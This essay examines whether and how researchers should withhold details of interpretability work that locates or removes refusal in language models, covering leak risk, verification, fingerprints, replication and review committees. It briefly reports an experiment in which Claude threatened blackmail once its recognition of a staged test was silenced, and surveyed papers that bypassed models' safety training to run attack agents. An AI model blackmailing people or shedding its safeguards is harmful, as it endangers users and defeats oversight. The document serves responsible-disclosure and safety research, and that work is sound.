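Vetting tends to favour people at established institutions, whose employers a committee recognises. Excluding others would be a serious loss in interpretability, where the 2024 refusal paper came out of a mentoring programme and a forum post pointed out a possible flaw in the paper. A reviewer who relied on affiliation might have turned away the post's writer. Committees can reduce the problem by considering an applicant's earlier work or a recommendation from someone they trust, but they would still miss people who have neither.

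Sharing the withheld material with more people makes a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, a figure invented for illustration. With n recipients, the chance that nobody leaks it is 0.98^n.

| Recipients | Chance that nobody leaks |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |

Confidentiality agreements may lower the 2%, but a file can't be retrieved once someone has posted it. A better protection is to send each group only what it can use. If a hosting site is told only how to recognise altered copies, it can't leak anything that would help someone make one.

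The damage from a leak also depends on how long the team planned to withhold the material. If it planned to publish everything after 90 days and the material leaks on day 60, defenders lose the last 30 days they had to prepare, but if it never planned to publish, they lose protection that was meant to last indefinitely. Longer restrictions therefore call for sharing with fewer people, which puts outsiders at a greater disadvantage.

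In software, a deadline limits the delay. Landolt and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to patch but short enough to make it hurry. The industry settled on 90 days, sometimes with 30 more, after which the researcher normally publishes.

In Navaie's scheme, by contrast, the team must publicly record a date or condition for reconsidering each restriction. If the restriction continues past that date, anyone can challenge it, and a new committee reviews the case. At least half of the committee's members must have taken no part in the original decision. This makes a restriction hard to forget, but the date leads to a review, not publication, so a cautious committee could keep renewing the restriction for years.

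Automatic publication would not suit open models, because attackers can keep using unrepaired copies. For the same reason, a promise to publish "once the weakness is fixed" could amount to a promise never to publish. A team can choose conditions that can be met. It might release the method once most users have moved to a newer model that resists it, or once someone else has published an equivalent, since withholding it would then no longer protect anyone.

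When a private report has no such condition, the public may never learn what came of it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the geneticist Harold Garner devised a way to mark laboratory strains with a genetic barcode so that investigators could trace a weapon to its source. He feared that publishing the method would help people avoid detection, so he wrote a paper for a few government agencies instead. It isn't publicly known whether any of them used the idea.

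Microsoft planned more carefully for the long term. Its agreement with IBBIS allows for releasing material when the risk falls and for passing it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund answering requests for as long as the restriction lasts. Few interpretability teams could afford an endowment, but a small team that restricts access to its code should at least decide who will answer requests after its members leave.

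## Checking a result whose details are withheld

Most readers never see a paper's restricted material, so they must judge the result from what the team published. If the result is wrong, people may rely on a defence that doesn't work. Suppose a paper reports which part of a model produces refusal, and a company that lets customers retrain the model freezes that part so that retraining can't change it. If refusal depends on other parts, a customer can still train it away, and the company may have stopped looking for a better defence.

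Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that freezing parts of a model didn't stop retraining attacks, but two teams reported in 2025 that freezing the parts they had located kept a model safe during retraining. To find out why the results differ, other researchers would need to know exactly what each team froze and how it measured safety.

### What each omission hides

The table covers the parts of a refusal study that a team might withhold, including the model's answers to harmful requests.

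| Missing part | What readers can't check | What could partly replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | Whether the safeguard fails often or only occasionally | Repeating the experiment |
| Controls | Whether any similar damage would have the same effect | New controls, if the method is public |
| General method | Whether the search was sound | A check by an outside team with access |
| Layer coordinates | Whether a defence covers the right place | A new search, if the method is public |
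| Fitted directions | Whether a monitor reads the right signal | Fitting new ones with public prompts |
| Prompts | Whether the result depends on the choice of requests | Tests with other prompts |
| Code | Whether the experiment matches its description | Rebuilding the code from the text |
| Answers to harmful requests | Whether the judge labelled them correctly | The judge's error rate on a sample that people checked |
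| Altered weights | Whether that exact model behaves as reported | Making a comparable model |

Missing code is a bigger problem than missing coordinates, which readers can recompute from the method. Shi and colleagues, who withheld their code, concede that verification "rests entirely on the description in the method section" and that rebuilding the code will take readers engineering effort. If the rebuilt code gives a different result, readers can't tell whether the paper or the rebuild is wrong.

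Readers can still check some of that paper without the code. The altered model is public, so anyone can measure how often it refuses. Shi and colleagues also published how many answers received each label, so readers can recompute the rates under a different counting rule. For example, the unaltered model refused 5 of 100 harmless requests and ran out of space before finishing its answers to 21 others. Its rate of needless refusal is 5% if only clear refusals count, but 26% if unfinished answers count too. An AI judge assigned the labels and no person reviewed them, so readers would need the answers themselves to check the labels.

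Releasing code doesn't always let readers repeat a study either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truth, comes with code and summary results but no altered weights, saved probes or raw activations. Readers can redraw its figures on an ordinary computer, but this checks only the plotting, not the experiments. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) measured 263 models that other people had already released, so readers can measure the same models without the study's code. A refusal study on an open-weight model has part of this advantage, because readers can start from the same original model.

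### A replication that ran into missing code

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for safety, at scales from single weights to whole layers. Li and colleagues reasoned that a method that finds a real safety region should find roughly the same one whichever harmful requests it uses, so they ran each method with ten sets of requests and compared the regions.

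The overlap score is the number of parts that appear in all ten regions divided by the number that appear in at least one. A score of 1 means the method found the same region every time. For three of the methods, most scores fell between 0.28 and 0.72, though one method scored 0.01 on one model.

These scores may look worse than they are. A part has to appear in all ten regions to count as shared, so one unusual set of requests can lower the score a lot. Ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would share almost nothing, so even a score of 0.28 suggests a stable core. But some of this core also handles ordinary requests. When Li and colleagues removed the parts that also mattered for harmless requests, one method's score on one model fell from 0.62 to 0.16.

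The choice of requests also affected how stable a region seemed. For one method, nine of the ten sets came from the same source. The overlap fell by only 3.3% when Li and colleagues added one of these nine last, but by 23.7% when they added the set from the original paper last. A replicator who draws every test from one source could therefore mistake a quirk of that source for a property of the model. If a team withholds its prompts, a reader who finds a different region can't tell whether the prompts or a mistake caused the difference.

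The fourth method, which Shen Li and a different team published in 2025, looks for a run of neighbouring layers. Its first stage finds a rough range by comparing how a model processes harmful and harmless requests. Li and colleagues repeated this stage with nine new sets of harmful requests and got very similar patterns on all four models.

The second stage makes the range precise. The researchers strengthen or weaken a group of layers and count how many of 731 harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process, the model then refuses. The code that decided whether an answer was a refusal wasn't available, so Li and colleagues wrote two replacements, one that looked for stock phrases and one that used GPT-4 as a judge.

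Their results differed from the original on three of the four models. On Llama 2, neither replacement gave the published number of refusals, even with the model unmodified. On Llama 3, the size of the effect didn't match, and on Phi 3 the boundary of the region was in a different place. When Li and colleagues tried two other sets of harmless questions, the boundaries moved again.

The mismatch on Llama 2 can't come from a wrong location, because the unmodified model has no altered layers. Differences in scoring or in how the model generated its answers could explain it. GPT-4's judgments closely matched those of one of the researchers on 100 answers per model, with agreement between 0.88 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. This shows that GPT-4 judged refusals sensibly, but not that it judged them the same way as the missing code it replaced.

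Li and colleagues don't explain why the code was missing, and there is no reason to assume that anyone withheld it for safety. The rest of the method's code was public, and a program that counts refusals of harmless questions would be almost useless to an attacker. A team that restricts its other code can usually still publish its scoring code, which would spare replicators this problem.

Li and colleagues say that their results concern the consistency of these methods and don't disprove the benefits that earlier papers reported. They didn't test whether freezing an unstable region still protects a model. But a company that plans to freeze a region has good reason to ask whether different requests would have identified a different region.

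### How often outsiders check

Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%.

When a sample of n papers contains no checked paper, the upper end of this type of interval is 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 27.8% for ten papers. Only two of the ten were about mechanistic interpretability, and for two papers the upper end would be 66%, so the pilot provides very little evidence about that field. Navaie also coded all ten papers himself, and the interval doesn't account for coding mistakes. He plans a larger study with at least 30 papers and a second coder. If it also found no checked papers among 30, the upper end would fall to 11.4%.

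The measure probably misses some checks, because a paper can't cite a replication that appears after it. The 2024 refusal paper, for example, might well fail Navaie's test, although other teams have since repeated its experiment. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that papers are published before outsiders check them than that outsiders never check them. That is still a concern when a team withholds its method, because later readers can't easily check the result themselves.

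In a second, less bleak audit in the same paper, Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on several practices. He writes that independent verification was near zero in every group of papers, but its average score in his own table is about 0.6. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because he published the scores.

### Asking an outside team to repeat the study

The most direct remedy is to give a named outside team the restricted files and let it publish what it finds. Controlled access in Navaie's disclosure ladder allows this. The botulinum case shows the benefit, since other laboratories received the strain and only then discovered that an existing antitoxin worked.

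The outside team can rerun the original code on the original files, which shows whether the paper reports its experiment accurately. It can also write new code and choose new prompts, which shows whether the finding holds up and is more likely to expose a mistake in the original design. This second check takes much longer, so the publishing team may be tempted to commission only the first and describe the result as independently verified.

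Both teams should agree in advance on what would count as a match, because results vary even when nobody has made a mistake. Shi and colleagues ran the same test twice on one model, with identical prompts and settings, and got refusal rates of 94.9% and 96.1%. They estimate that noise accounts for 1 to 3 percentage points in any such rate. Suppose the hypothetical team that found a second refusal mechanism reports that refusals fell to 10% on 200 prompts, and the outside team gets 14% on 200 new ones. Chance alone would often produce a gap of that size, but a result of 60% would be a failed replication.

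An exact match is also the wrong test for altered models, because the ones Young rebuilt from stored settings didn't exactly reproduce the originals. The same problem occurs outside refusal removal. *TabOmics* (2026), a model for biological data, comes with full training recipes, but rerunning them doesn't produce identical weights, partly because the original runs weren't set up to be fully repeatable. Others can still repeat the evaluation using the released weights. An outside team can similarly test the restricted weights directly, then build its own version and compare how the two behave.

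Other researchers still have to trust the outside team. If the original team picks a friendly team, the check may not be very demanding. Navaie suggests choosing some safety claims by lottery for independent checking, so that a laboratory can't steer reviewers towards its strongest work. He also suggests that funders reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Funding the work matters because a replicator under a confidentiality agreement may spend months on a study and be allowed to publish only a short report.

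The team could more easily keep the altered model on its own server and accept test prompts from outsiders. NeurIPS doesn't require authors to release code, but in its checklist, which *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) reproduces, it asks for "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility" and lists access to a hosted model as an example. The server could return only a label for each answer, so nobody receives harmful text. Outsiders could then try prompts the team had never seen, but they couldn't check the labels or confirm that the server was running the model in the paper.

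### Fixing the files with a fingerprint

A team can also publish a cryptographic hash of each file it withholds. A hash is a short string calculated from the file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to reconstruct an unknown file from its hash. If the team later releases the file or shows it to a reviewer, anyone with the file can recalculate the hash and see whether the file has changed since the hash was published.

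Anthropic does this for security flaws that its model Claude finds in open-source software. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), its public ledger shows only a fingerprint and a date until the company has warned the software's maintainers. The ledger then adds the flaw's severity and, when the disclosure period ends, the project's name and the type of flaw. At that point readers can usually download the underlying document and check it against the fingerprint. The document contains a separate fingerprint of the program that demonstrates the flaw, which commits Anthropic to that program without revealing it. A team studying refusal could fingerprint its code and fitted directions in the same way.

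Anthropic (2026) notes on the ledger that a fingerprint's listed date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first published the fingerprint. So outsiders can be sure only that the file existed when they first saw its fingerprint. A team that wants to prove an earlier date can deposit the fingerprint with an independent archive.

A matching fingerprint shows only that a file is unchanged, not that its contents are correct. In November 2026, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings. The fingerprints could not have revealed the duplicates, because differently worded descriptions of the same flaw have different fingerprints.

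If a file contains only a short secret, such as a layer number, an attacker can calculate the fingerprint of every possible value and see which one matches. To prevent this, the team can add a long random string to the file before calculating the fingerprint and keep that string secret until release.

A dishonest team could publish fingerprints of ten rival explanations and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Anthropic keeps every fingerprint on its public ledger, even after withdrawing a finding, so readers can count the entries whose contents it never revealed. A research team would need a similar public list.

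Honest teams can make mistakes with fingerprints too. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a comparison in which the researchers recorded the models' fingerprints only at the start. During the comparison, the software that loaded the models automatically replaced two models' files. Later requests to those models ran on the new files, but the report listed only the old fingerprints. The researchers now also fingerprint each model after testing it.

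### Publishing the method on a weaker model

Researchers can also publish the full method for a weak model and only the results for a stronger one. The weak model should be unable to help much with anything dangerous, even if it never refused. Readers can then repeat the weak-model part of the study and look for errors in the search, the controls and the scoring.

If the method works unchanged on a strong open-weight model, attackers can use it there, and the team has protected very little. If it doesn't, a successful check on the weak model is poor evidence about the strong one. In Li and colleagues' tests, the method that scored 0.01 for overlap on one model scored 0.45 on another of about the same size. Repeating Shi and colleagues' study on a small model of the older design wouldn't have shown that the common shortcut fails on their large one.

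This approach therefore works best when something other than secrecy about the method keeps attackers out. The clearest example is a strong hosted model, because outsiders can't change its internals even if they know how. The approach may also work for an open model if adapting the method takes substantial engineering, at least until someone does it. In both cases, readers still have to trust the team's claims about the strong model or rely on an outside team with access to it.

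### Reporting controls and failed attempts

Reporting controls and failed attempts helps readers judge a result even if they can't repeat it. Suppose a team tests 20 places in a model that have nothing to do with refusal, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If one passes and the paper leaves out the 19 failures, the result would look convincing because readers couldn't see that it might easily be luck.

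Shi and colleagues are fairly open about the limits of their evidence. They tested only one random direction as a control and say that several would be needed to rule out other explanations in general. They also tried 12 versions of one edit on 73 prompts, and warn that picking the best of the 12 afterwards makes the comparison less reliable.

A list of failures can help attackers a little, because they learn where not to look. A team can avoid most of this by reporting how many places it tried and how the results varied, without naming the places. Readers can't confirm that the list is complete, but the team can make it more credible by publishing a cryptographic hash of its research plan before starting and releasing the plan with the paper. Readers could then see whether the paper leaves out any planned tests.

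None of these checks work if the team hasn't kept adequate records of its experiments. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* could not reproduce its own published score of 57%, because the individual outputs hadn't been kept and the version of the code on record didn't yet exist when the run began. An outsider may be able to fill such a gap if the team publishes its files, but not if it withholds them. A team that withholds its files therefore needs to save the outputs, settings and code version for every run it reports.

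## Who decides, in laboratories, conferences and review committees

Arditi's team decided on its own to publish the refusal direction, and by the time NeurIPS reviewed the paper, anyone could run the method. A team inside a company may have less freedom, because its employer can overrule it. Conferences can reject a paper that handles misuse badly, and Navaie wants a committee to approve anything a team withholds. These arrangements differ mainly in whether those who want to publish a detail or those who want to withhold it have to give reasons.

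### Laboratories that keep results private by default

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. One of its reasons was that work meant to make AI safer might also help others build more powerful systems.

Conjecture, the AI company whose secrecy policy came up in the 2023 debate, worked out a similar idea in much more detail and posted nearly all of the policy online. The policy assigns every project one of three levels of secrecy.

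| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open the project further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every project member and the company's infohazard coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as the whole company or another laboratory | Every project member agrees, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing; the company assumes it can't take the information back |

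Conjecture's policy is meant to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, of ideas that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Employees hear about a secret project only if they need to, because every extra person makes a leak more likely. Conjecture calculates that if each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, there is only a 21% chance that all of them will.

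Connor Leahy, the head of the company, was the infohazard coordinator and knew about every secret and private project. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to agree unless he could show that the case was more complicated. Opening up a project was much harder, because a single member could block it.

People who know a secret can agree in writing to share certain facts about it with a wider group. Employees who are asked directly should admit that they are withholding information and explain why. Anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job, however senior they are, but the company promises to be lenient about honest mistakes. It also planned to keep its trained models private by default and consider releasing them case by case, with advice from outside researchers. Leahy explained in a forum comment that Conjecture wanted to make sharing deliberate, not as difficult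 as possible.

A laboratory that studies refusal couldn't copy this policy unchanged, because it covers only information that speeds up AGI. Its examples are mostly about training networks faster. A method for removing refusal would fall outside the policy unless it also made models more capable. Conjecture says it would have to extend the policy explicitly to cover anything else.

The policy also calls for sharing secrets by word of mouth and keeping them out of writing where possible. This reduces the risk of leaks, but a team that withholds its files needs written records so that outsiders can check the result later. For refusal research, an archive that only a few people can open would be safer than an unwritten secret.

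### Safety and commercial secrecy at larger companies

Larger AI companies also hold some research back. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how other fields handle dangerous information, describes two statements from 2023. Anthropic said that it rarely published research on capabilities because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing its findings openly.

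Neither statement is about interpretability, and Anthropic publishes a good deal of interpretability research. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, its chief executive, Amodei, urges Google DeepMind, OpenAI and academic researchers to put more effort into looking inside models before those models become too powerful. In the same passage, he says that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially to gain "a unique advantage", particularly in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. He presents this as a reason for competitors to invest too.

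These aims are compatible, but they give the company different reasons to keep a result private. An insight into how a model makes decisions could be valuable to customers, useful to attackers, or both. If Anthropic withheld such a result, outsiders could not tell which reason was decisive. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, warns of a company adopting an overly strict release policy to protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

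Commercial interest can also favour publication. Wasil and colleagues point out that papers attract investors and talented staff. A company may therefore publish impressive findings too quickly and embarrassing ones too slowly, and it may make either decision without considering the risk of misuse.

Amodei proposes that governments require companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Outsiders would then know what a company does with its findings, though not necessarily why it withholds a particular one.

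### A closed model and an open set of tools

A company that publishes research on its own hosted model keeps the weights, which changes what readers can do with the paper. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found a small set of patterns in Claude's activations, each tied to a word, that the model seems to use for reasoning that doesn't appear in its output.

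Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant in a scenario designed to tempt it into blackmailing an executive. The model never does so in the ordinary version. Patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" suggested that it had recognised the scenario as staged, and when the researchers silenced those patterns, it threatened blackmail in some runs. For a release decision, this is quite similar to a refusal experiment, because the researchers found something in the model whose removal makes it behave worse.

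In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders it had trained on its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Sparse autoencoders pick out combinations of a model's units that match concepts people can recognise.

| Part | Claude study | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Written account | Public | Public |
| Tools | Code for the core methods public | Trained autoencoders public |
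| Demonstration | Public, on open-weight models | Public, on Gemma models |
| Weights of the model studied | Kept by Anthropic | Already public |

Readers, including attackers, can run Anthropic's code on open-weight models, but they can't repeat the blackmail experiment on Claude. Anthropic could therefore describe the experiment openly at little risk to Claude. The remaining risk is that somebody will use the method to look for similar patterns in an open model. With Gemma Scope, readers have both the tools and the model, so they can find a concept and alter it on their own computers. That is a strong reason to check what such tools reveal about safeguards before releasing them. But the 2024 refusal method was already public and much simpler, so people who only wanted to strip refusal from a Gemma model had little need for Gemma Scope.

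Anthropic also let some outsiders see the Claude study early. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that they had several discussions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June. The two neuroscientists had helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work. Anthropic was still revising the report at the time, partly in response to their questions, and they mark the passages in their commentary that discuss findings made after their first draft. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces them and the other experts Anthropic invited.

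Anthropic chose these commentators, which limits their independence, and their role was to comment on the science, not to judge whether to publish it. But the exchange still weakens a common excuse for purely internal review, because a company that can discuss an unfinished study with outside neuroscientists for weeks can also show one to an outside expert on misuse.

### What NeurIPS asks its authors

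Most researchers don't work at a large AI company, and a conference may be the only institution that asks them about misuse. NeurIPS required a statement on broader impacts in 2020 and introduced a checklist in 2021. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and add a sentence or two of explanation. Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes them with the paper. It rejects papers without the checklist.

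Authors are asked in one question to describe safeguards for the "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse". That would cover an altered model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but not obviously layer coordinates printed in the paper, which are neither a model nor data in the usual sense.

In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become less safe after extra training in reasoning. In two of them, silencing units linked to reasoning made the models safer again, while silencing random units did not. They concluded that the extra training had masked the safety mechanisms without removing them. They then developed a way to restore the mechanisms by adjusting a few layers, and released their code.

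They answered the safeguards question "NA" and explained, "We do not release any models or datasets." The explanation fits the question, and their method is a defence, so the answer probably did no harm. But a paper giving exact instructions for removing refusal from a popular open model could truthfully give the same explanation. Under the guidelines, "NA" means that a paper "poses no such risks", so a hurried reader might think the answer means the paper is safe in general.

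Another question, about positive and negative effects on society, does apply to such a paper. Its guidelines tell authors to point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use, and mention gated release as a possible precaution. But authors can comply by writing a paragraph about the danger without changing what they release. NeurIPS could close most of the gap by asking about risky information and code as well as data and models.

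The checklist also encourages disclosure. Authors must state whether the paper fully discloses everything readers need to reproduce the main results, and a team that withholds its search method has to answer no. Under the instructions, that answer is acceptable with a proper justification and is generally not a ground for rejection. Reviewers also cannot reject a paper merely for lacking code, unless the code is central to its contribution. The written rules therefore allow a partial release, and the team can explain it in the published checklist. A reviewer may still mark the paper down for being hard to check.

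### What security conferences ask

Computer security conferences have stricter rules about harm. Happe and Cito (2026) compared the 2026 rules of six of them in *Recognition Without Mitigation*. All six reserve the right to reject a paper that doesn't meet their ethical requirements, but the requirements vary a lot. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance.

USENIX Security has the most extensive requirements: researchers must include a titled ethics section, identify who could benefit or suffer, weigh the benefits against the harms, and explain why they decided to go ahead. They must also describe what they did to reduce the harms or list the ones that remain. This last requirement suits refusal research particularly well. A team could report that it had warned the developer of an open model, but it would also have to admit that copies already downloaded would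 stay vulnerable.

Even these rules contain little about deliberate misuse. Only USENIX Security and ACM CCS mention it in their requirements, and both make the obligation conditional. Happe and Cito expect authors to be able to satisfy most of the rules by writing about harm without preventing any.

### How authors behaved before the new rules

Happe and Cito also examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, most of them written before the new rules. Each paper presents an agent that uses a language model to break into computer systems. These papers are not interpretability research. Anyone can point a working agent at a new target, whereas a description of a refusal mechanism usually needs some work before someone can use it in an attack. The figures therefore don't measure how often interpretability teams withhold details, but they do show how authors tend to explain such decisions when nobody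 requires them to.

Half of the papers released neither code nor prompts, but few of those gave a reason.

| What the paper did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released the code | 21 | 39% |
| Printed attack prompts without releasing the code | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld or restricted the code for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Said nothing about availability | 23 | 43% |

Some authors of the 23 papers that give no reason for withholding material may have worried about misuse, while others may have wanted to keep an advantage or never got round to tidying up their code. Readers can't tell which reason applies to which paper, and that is a good argument for making teams state their reasons.

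Not releasing code or prompts wasn't a sign of greater care, either. The 27 papers that released them were more likely than the 27 that didn't to acknowledge that people could misuse the work (70% to 44%) and to include some countermeasure or advice for defenders (41% to 26%).

Of the papers surveyed, 57% acknowledged the danger of misuse, but only 15%, or eight papers, reported a specific countermeasure. For four of those eight, the only countermeasure was withholding or restricting code for security reasons. Four of the surveyed papers gave defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. By contrast, 91% described safeguards for their own experiments, such as running the agent in an isolated environment.

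In nine papers, researchers deliberately bypassed a model's safety training to make it carry out attacks, and none of the papers mentions telling the model's provider. In the one paper where researchers discovered new software vulnerabilities, they reported them to the vendors. Researchers seem to have a habit of disclosing flaws in ordinary software that doesn't extend to ways of getting past a model's refusals.

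Happe coded the papers himself and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models coded them again, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement. They could record only what the papers said, so they would have missed any private warning to a company. Even on a generous reading, which assumes that every silent paper withheld its code to prevent abuse and counts generic advice as a precaution, only 38 of the 54 papers took any precaution.

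### A committee that approves restrictions

Navaie's proposal in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would forbid that kind of silence. A team that wants to withhold something would have to convene a review committee of at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who took no part in the study, and an outside expert in the subject. The committee would fill in and sign a five-part form, and any missing part would itself be a reason to refuse the restriction.

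Here is how the form might look for the invented team that found a second refusal mechanism behind the first.

| Part of the form | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale | Someone with a downloaded copy removes both mechanisms and posts the result for others |
| How likely this is, and how much harm it would do | Likely soon after release, since an engineer with the code needs about an hour; harm depends on what the model can help people do |
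| What could reduce the risk | Publish an outline of the search and send the code only to the developer and an independent team |
| Level on the disclosure ladder | Controlled access for the code and fitted directions, delayed release for the method |
| When to reconsider | In 12 months, or sooner if someone publishes an equivalent method |

A public log then lists the kinds of material withheld, the disclosure level, the review date and the names of the people who signed. The paper also names the signatories. Anyone can challenge a restriction for being too broad or past its review date, or the committee for lacking independence. Challenges go to the partly new committee described earlier. Because the log names individuals, critics know whom to argue with and the members' reputations are at stake.

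The form would also help separate safety concerns from commercial ones. Navaie's disclosure ladder doesn't do this on its own, because he designed it for both dangerous information and trade secrets. A company worried only that a rival might copy its work would find it hard to complete the first two parts of the form. It could invent a threat, but named people would have to sign the document, and a later committee could examine it.

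The lead researcher's seat is harder to justify. They understand the result best, and the committee could hardly work without their help, but they also have the most to gain or lose from the decision. Navaie sets no voting rule, so it isn't clear whether the other two members could overrule them. If the lead researcher had to answer questions but couldn't vote, the committee would keep their expertise without the conflict of interest.

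If the necessary knowledge is proprietary, a company's own safety team can also take the place of the outside expert. Navaie requires a named external reviewer only when a paper claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk or deception, or when people will use it to justify a decision about deployment or governance. A paper that locates refusal in a model makes a more modest claim and probably wouldn't need one, so its committee could consist entirely of the company's employees. Navaie's scale is based on how heavily people will rely on a claim, but the danger of refusal research comes more from the details than from the claim.

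The bigger gap is that the committee meets only when a team wants to restrict something, so a team that publishes its code, coordinates and altered weights never has to fill in the form. Navaie's procedure would not have applied to the 2024 refusal paper, and it would have required more paperwork from Shi and colleagues, who withheld their code, than from Young, who released most of his altered models. Some teams might publish a borderline detail just to avoid the review.

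### Reviewing research before anyone decides to withhold

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups. They start with the research itself, so they would also apply to teams that plan to publish everything.

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report more about a paper's purpose, likely consequences and computing needs; make discussion of consequences normal |
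| Research leaders | Review possible consequences earlier in a project; praise researchers who point out harmful ones |
| Conferences and journals | Include consequences in peer review; set up a separate process that assesses papers by risk |

Early review would have helped Arditi's team at least a little. When the team's basic research turned into an attack, a supervisor could have asked whom to tell first. Partnership on AI acknowledges that much AI research reaches the public without peer review, and recommends that authors discuss consequences in that research too.

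Praising people who find problems addresses a real harm to careers, since a researcher who holds back a finding may lose the credit for it to someone less cautious. Partnership on AI notes that there may be no way to register a discovery without publishing it in full. Wasil and colleagues propose that laboratories store unpublished findings in private, time-stamped archives, which could solve this if other researchers accepted the dates as proof of when the findings were made.

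One of the group's rules of thumb is that the greater a paper's contribution, the greater its authors' responsibility to consider its impact. This rule fits research on refusal poorly, as does the 2023 post's ranking of risks, because a paper can add little to science and still give attackers what they need.

The two proposals would work better together. Partnership on AI's separate review process could identify risky papers regardless of what their authors planned to release, and Navaie's form and public log would then record any restriction. Reviewers should have to give reasons for allowing attack-ready detail as well as for withholding it.

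### Delay, cost and self-interest

Fully reviewing every paper would be wasteful. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory produces 40 interpretability papers a year and a full review takes three people two days each. Reviewing every paper would take 240 working days. If a one-hour screening of each paper picked out five for full review, the total would fall to 35 days, including five days of screening. Partnership on AI also recommends clearing low-risk work quickly. For refusal research, reviewers could screen papers very quickly by checking whether the experiment disabled a safeguard and whether outsiders can get the weights of a model on which the method works.

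Small groups would find even this difficult. The 2024 refusal paper came from a mentoring programme, which can't be expected to maintain a safety department for the occasional dangerous result. If publication required formal review, the companies with the largest staffs could comply most easily. Partnership on AI has suggested a shared pool of experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, who could advise on hard cases. A pool would also spare independent researchers from having to find three qualified strangers and tell them about an attack.

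Navaie expects laboratories to hesitate for competitive reasons. A laboratory that adopted his rules alone would have to pay for reviews and delay publication, while its rivals would not. Partnership on AI adds that talented young researchers may prefer an employer that lets them publish freely. Navaie's main solution is for conferences to impose the requirements on everyone who submits and reject papers that don't meet them. That works for authors who need a conference paper, but not for a company satisfied with a blog post or a hobbyist who posts code. He also suggests that funders and regulators include the requirements in their own rules.

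Internal review boards would be quicker and could more easily keep findings confidential. Wasil and colleagues recommend boards made up of a laboratory's own safety and security staff. These staff may know the model's weaknesses better than any outsider, but they work for the company whose reputation is at stake. If they find that the company's main safeguard is easy to remove, they could be pressured to call the finding too dangerous to publish. An outside member can't prevent that alone, but can ask for a threat model and refuse to sign off if nobody can supply one.

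Whether disclosure or withholding needs to be justified can also vary by detail. Conjecture's presumption of secrecy suits altered weights and ready-to-run code, because nobody can take them back once they are released and they help the least skilled attackers most. Navaie's presumption of openness is better for the central claim, the effect sizes and the controls, because outsiders need them to judge whether the safeguard works. The general method most needs a committee's review. It is useful to both honest researchers and attackers, it applies to future models, and the team that discovered it is poorly placed to weigh these considerations impartially.
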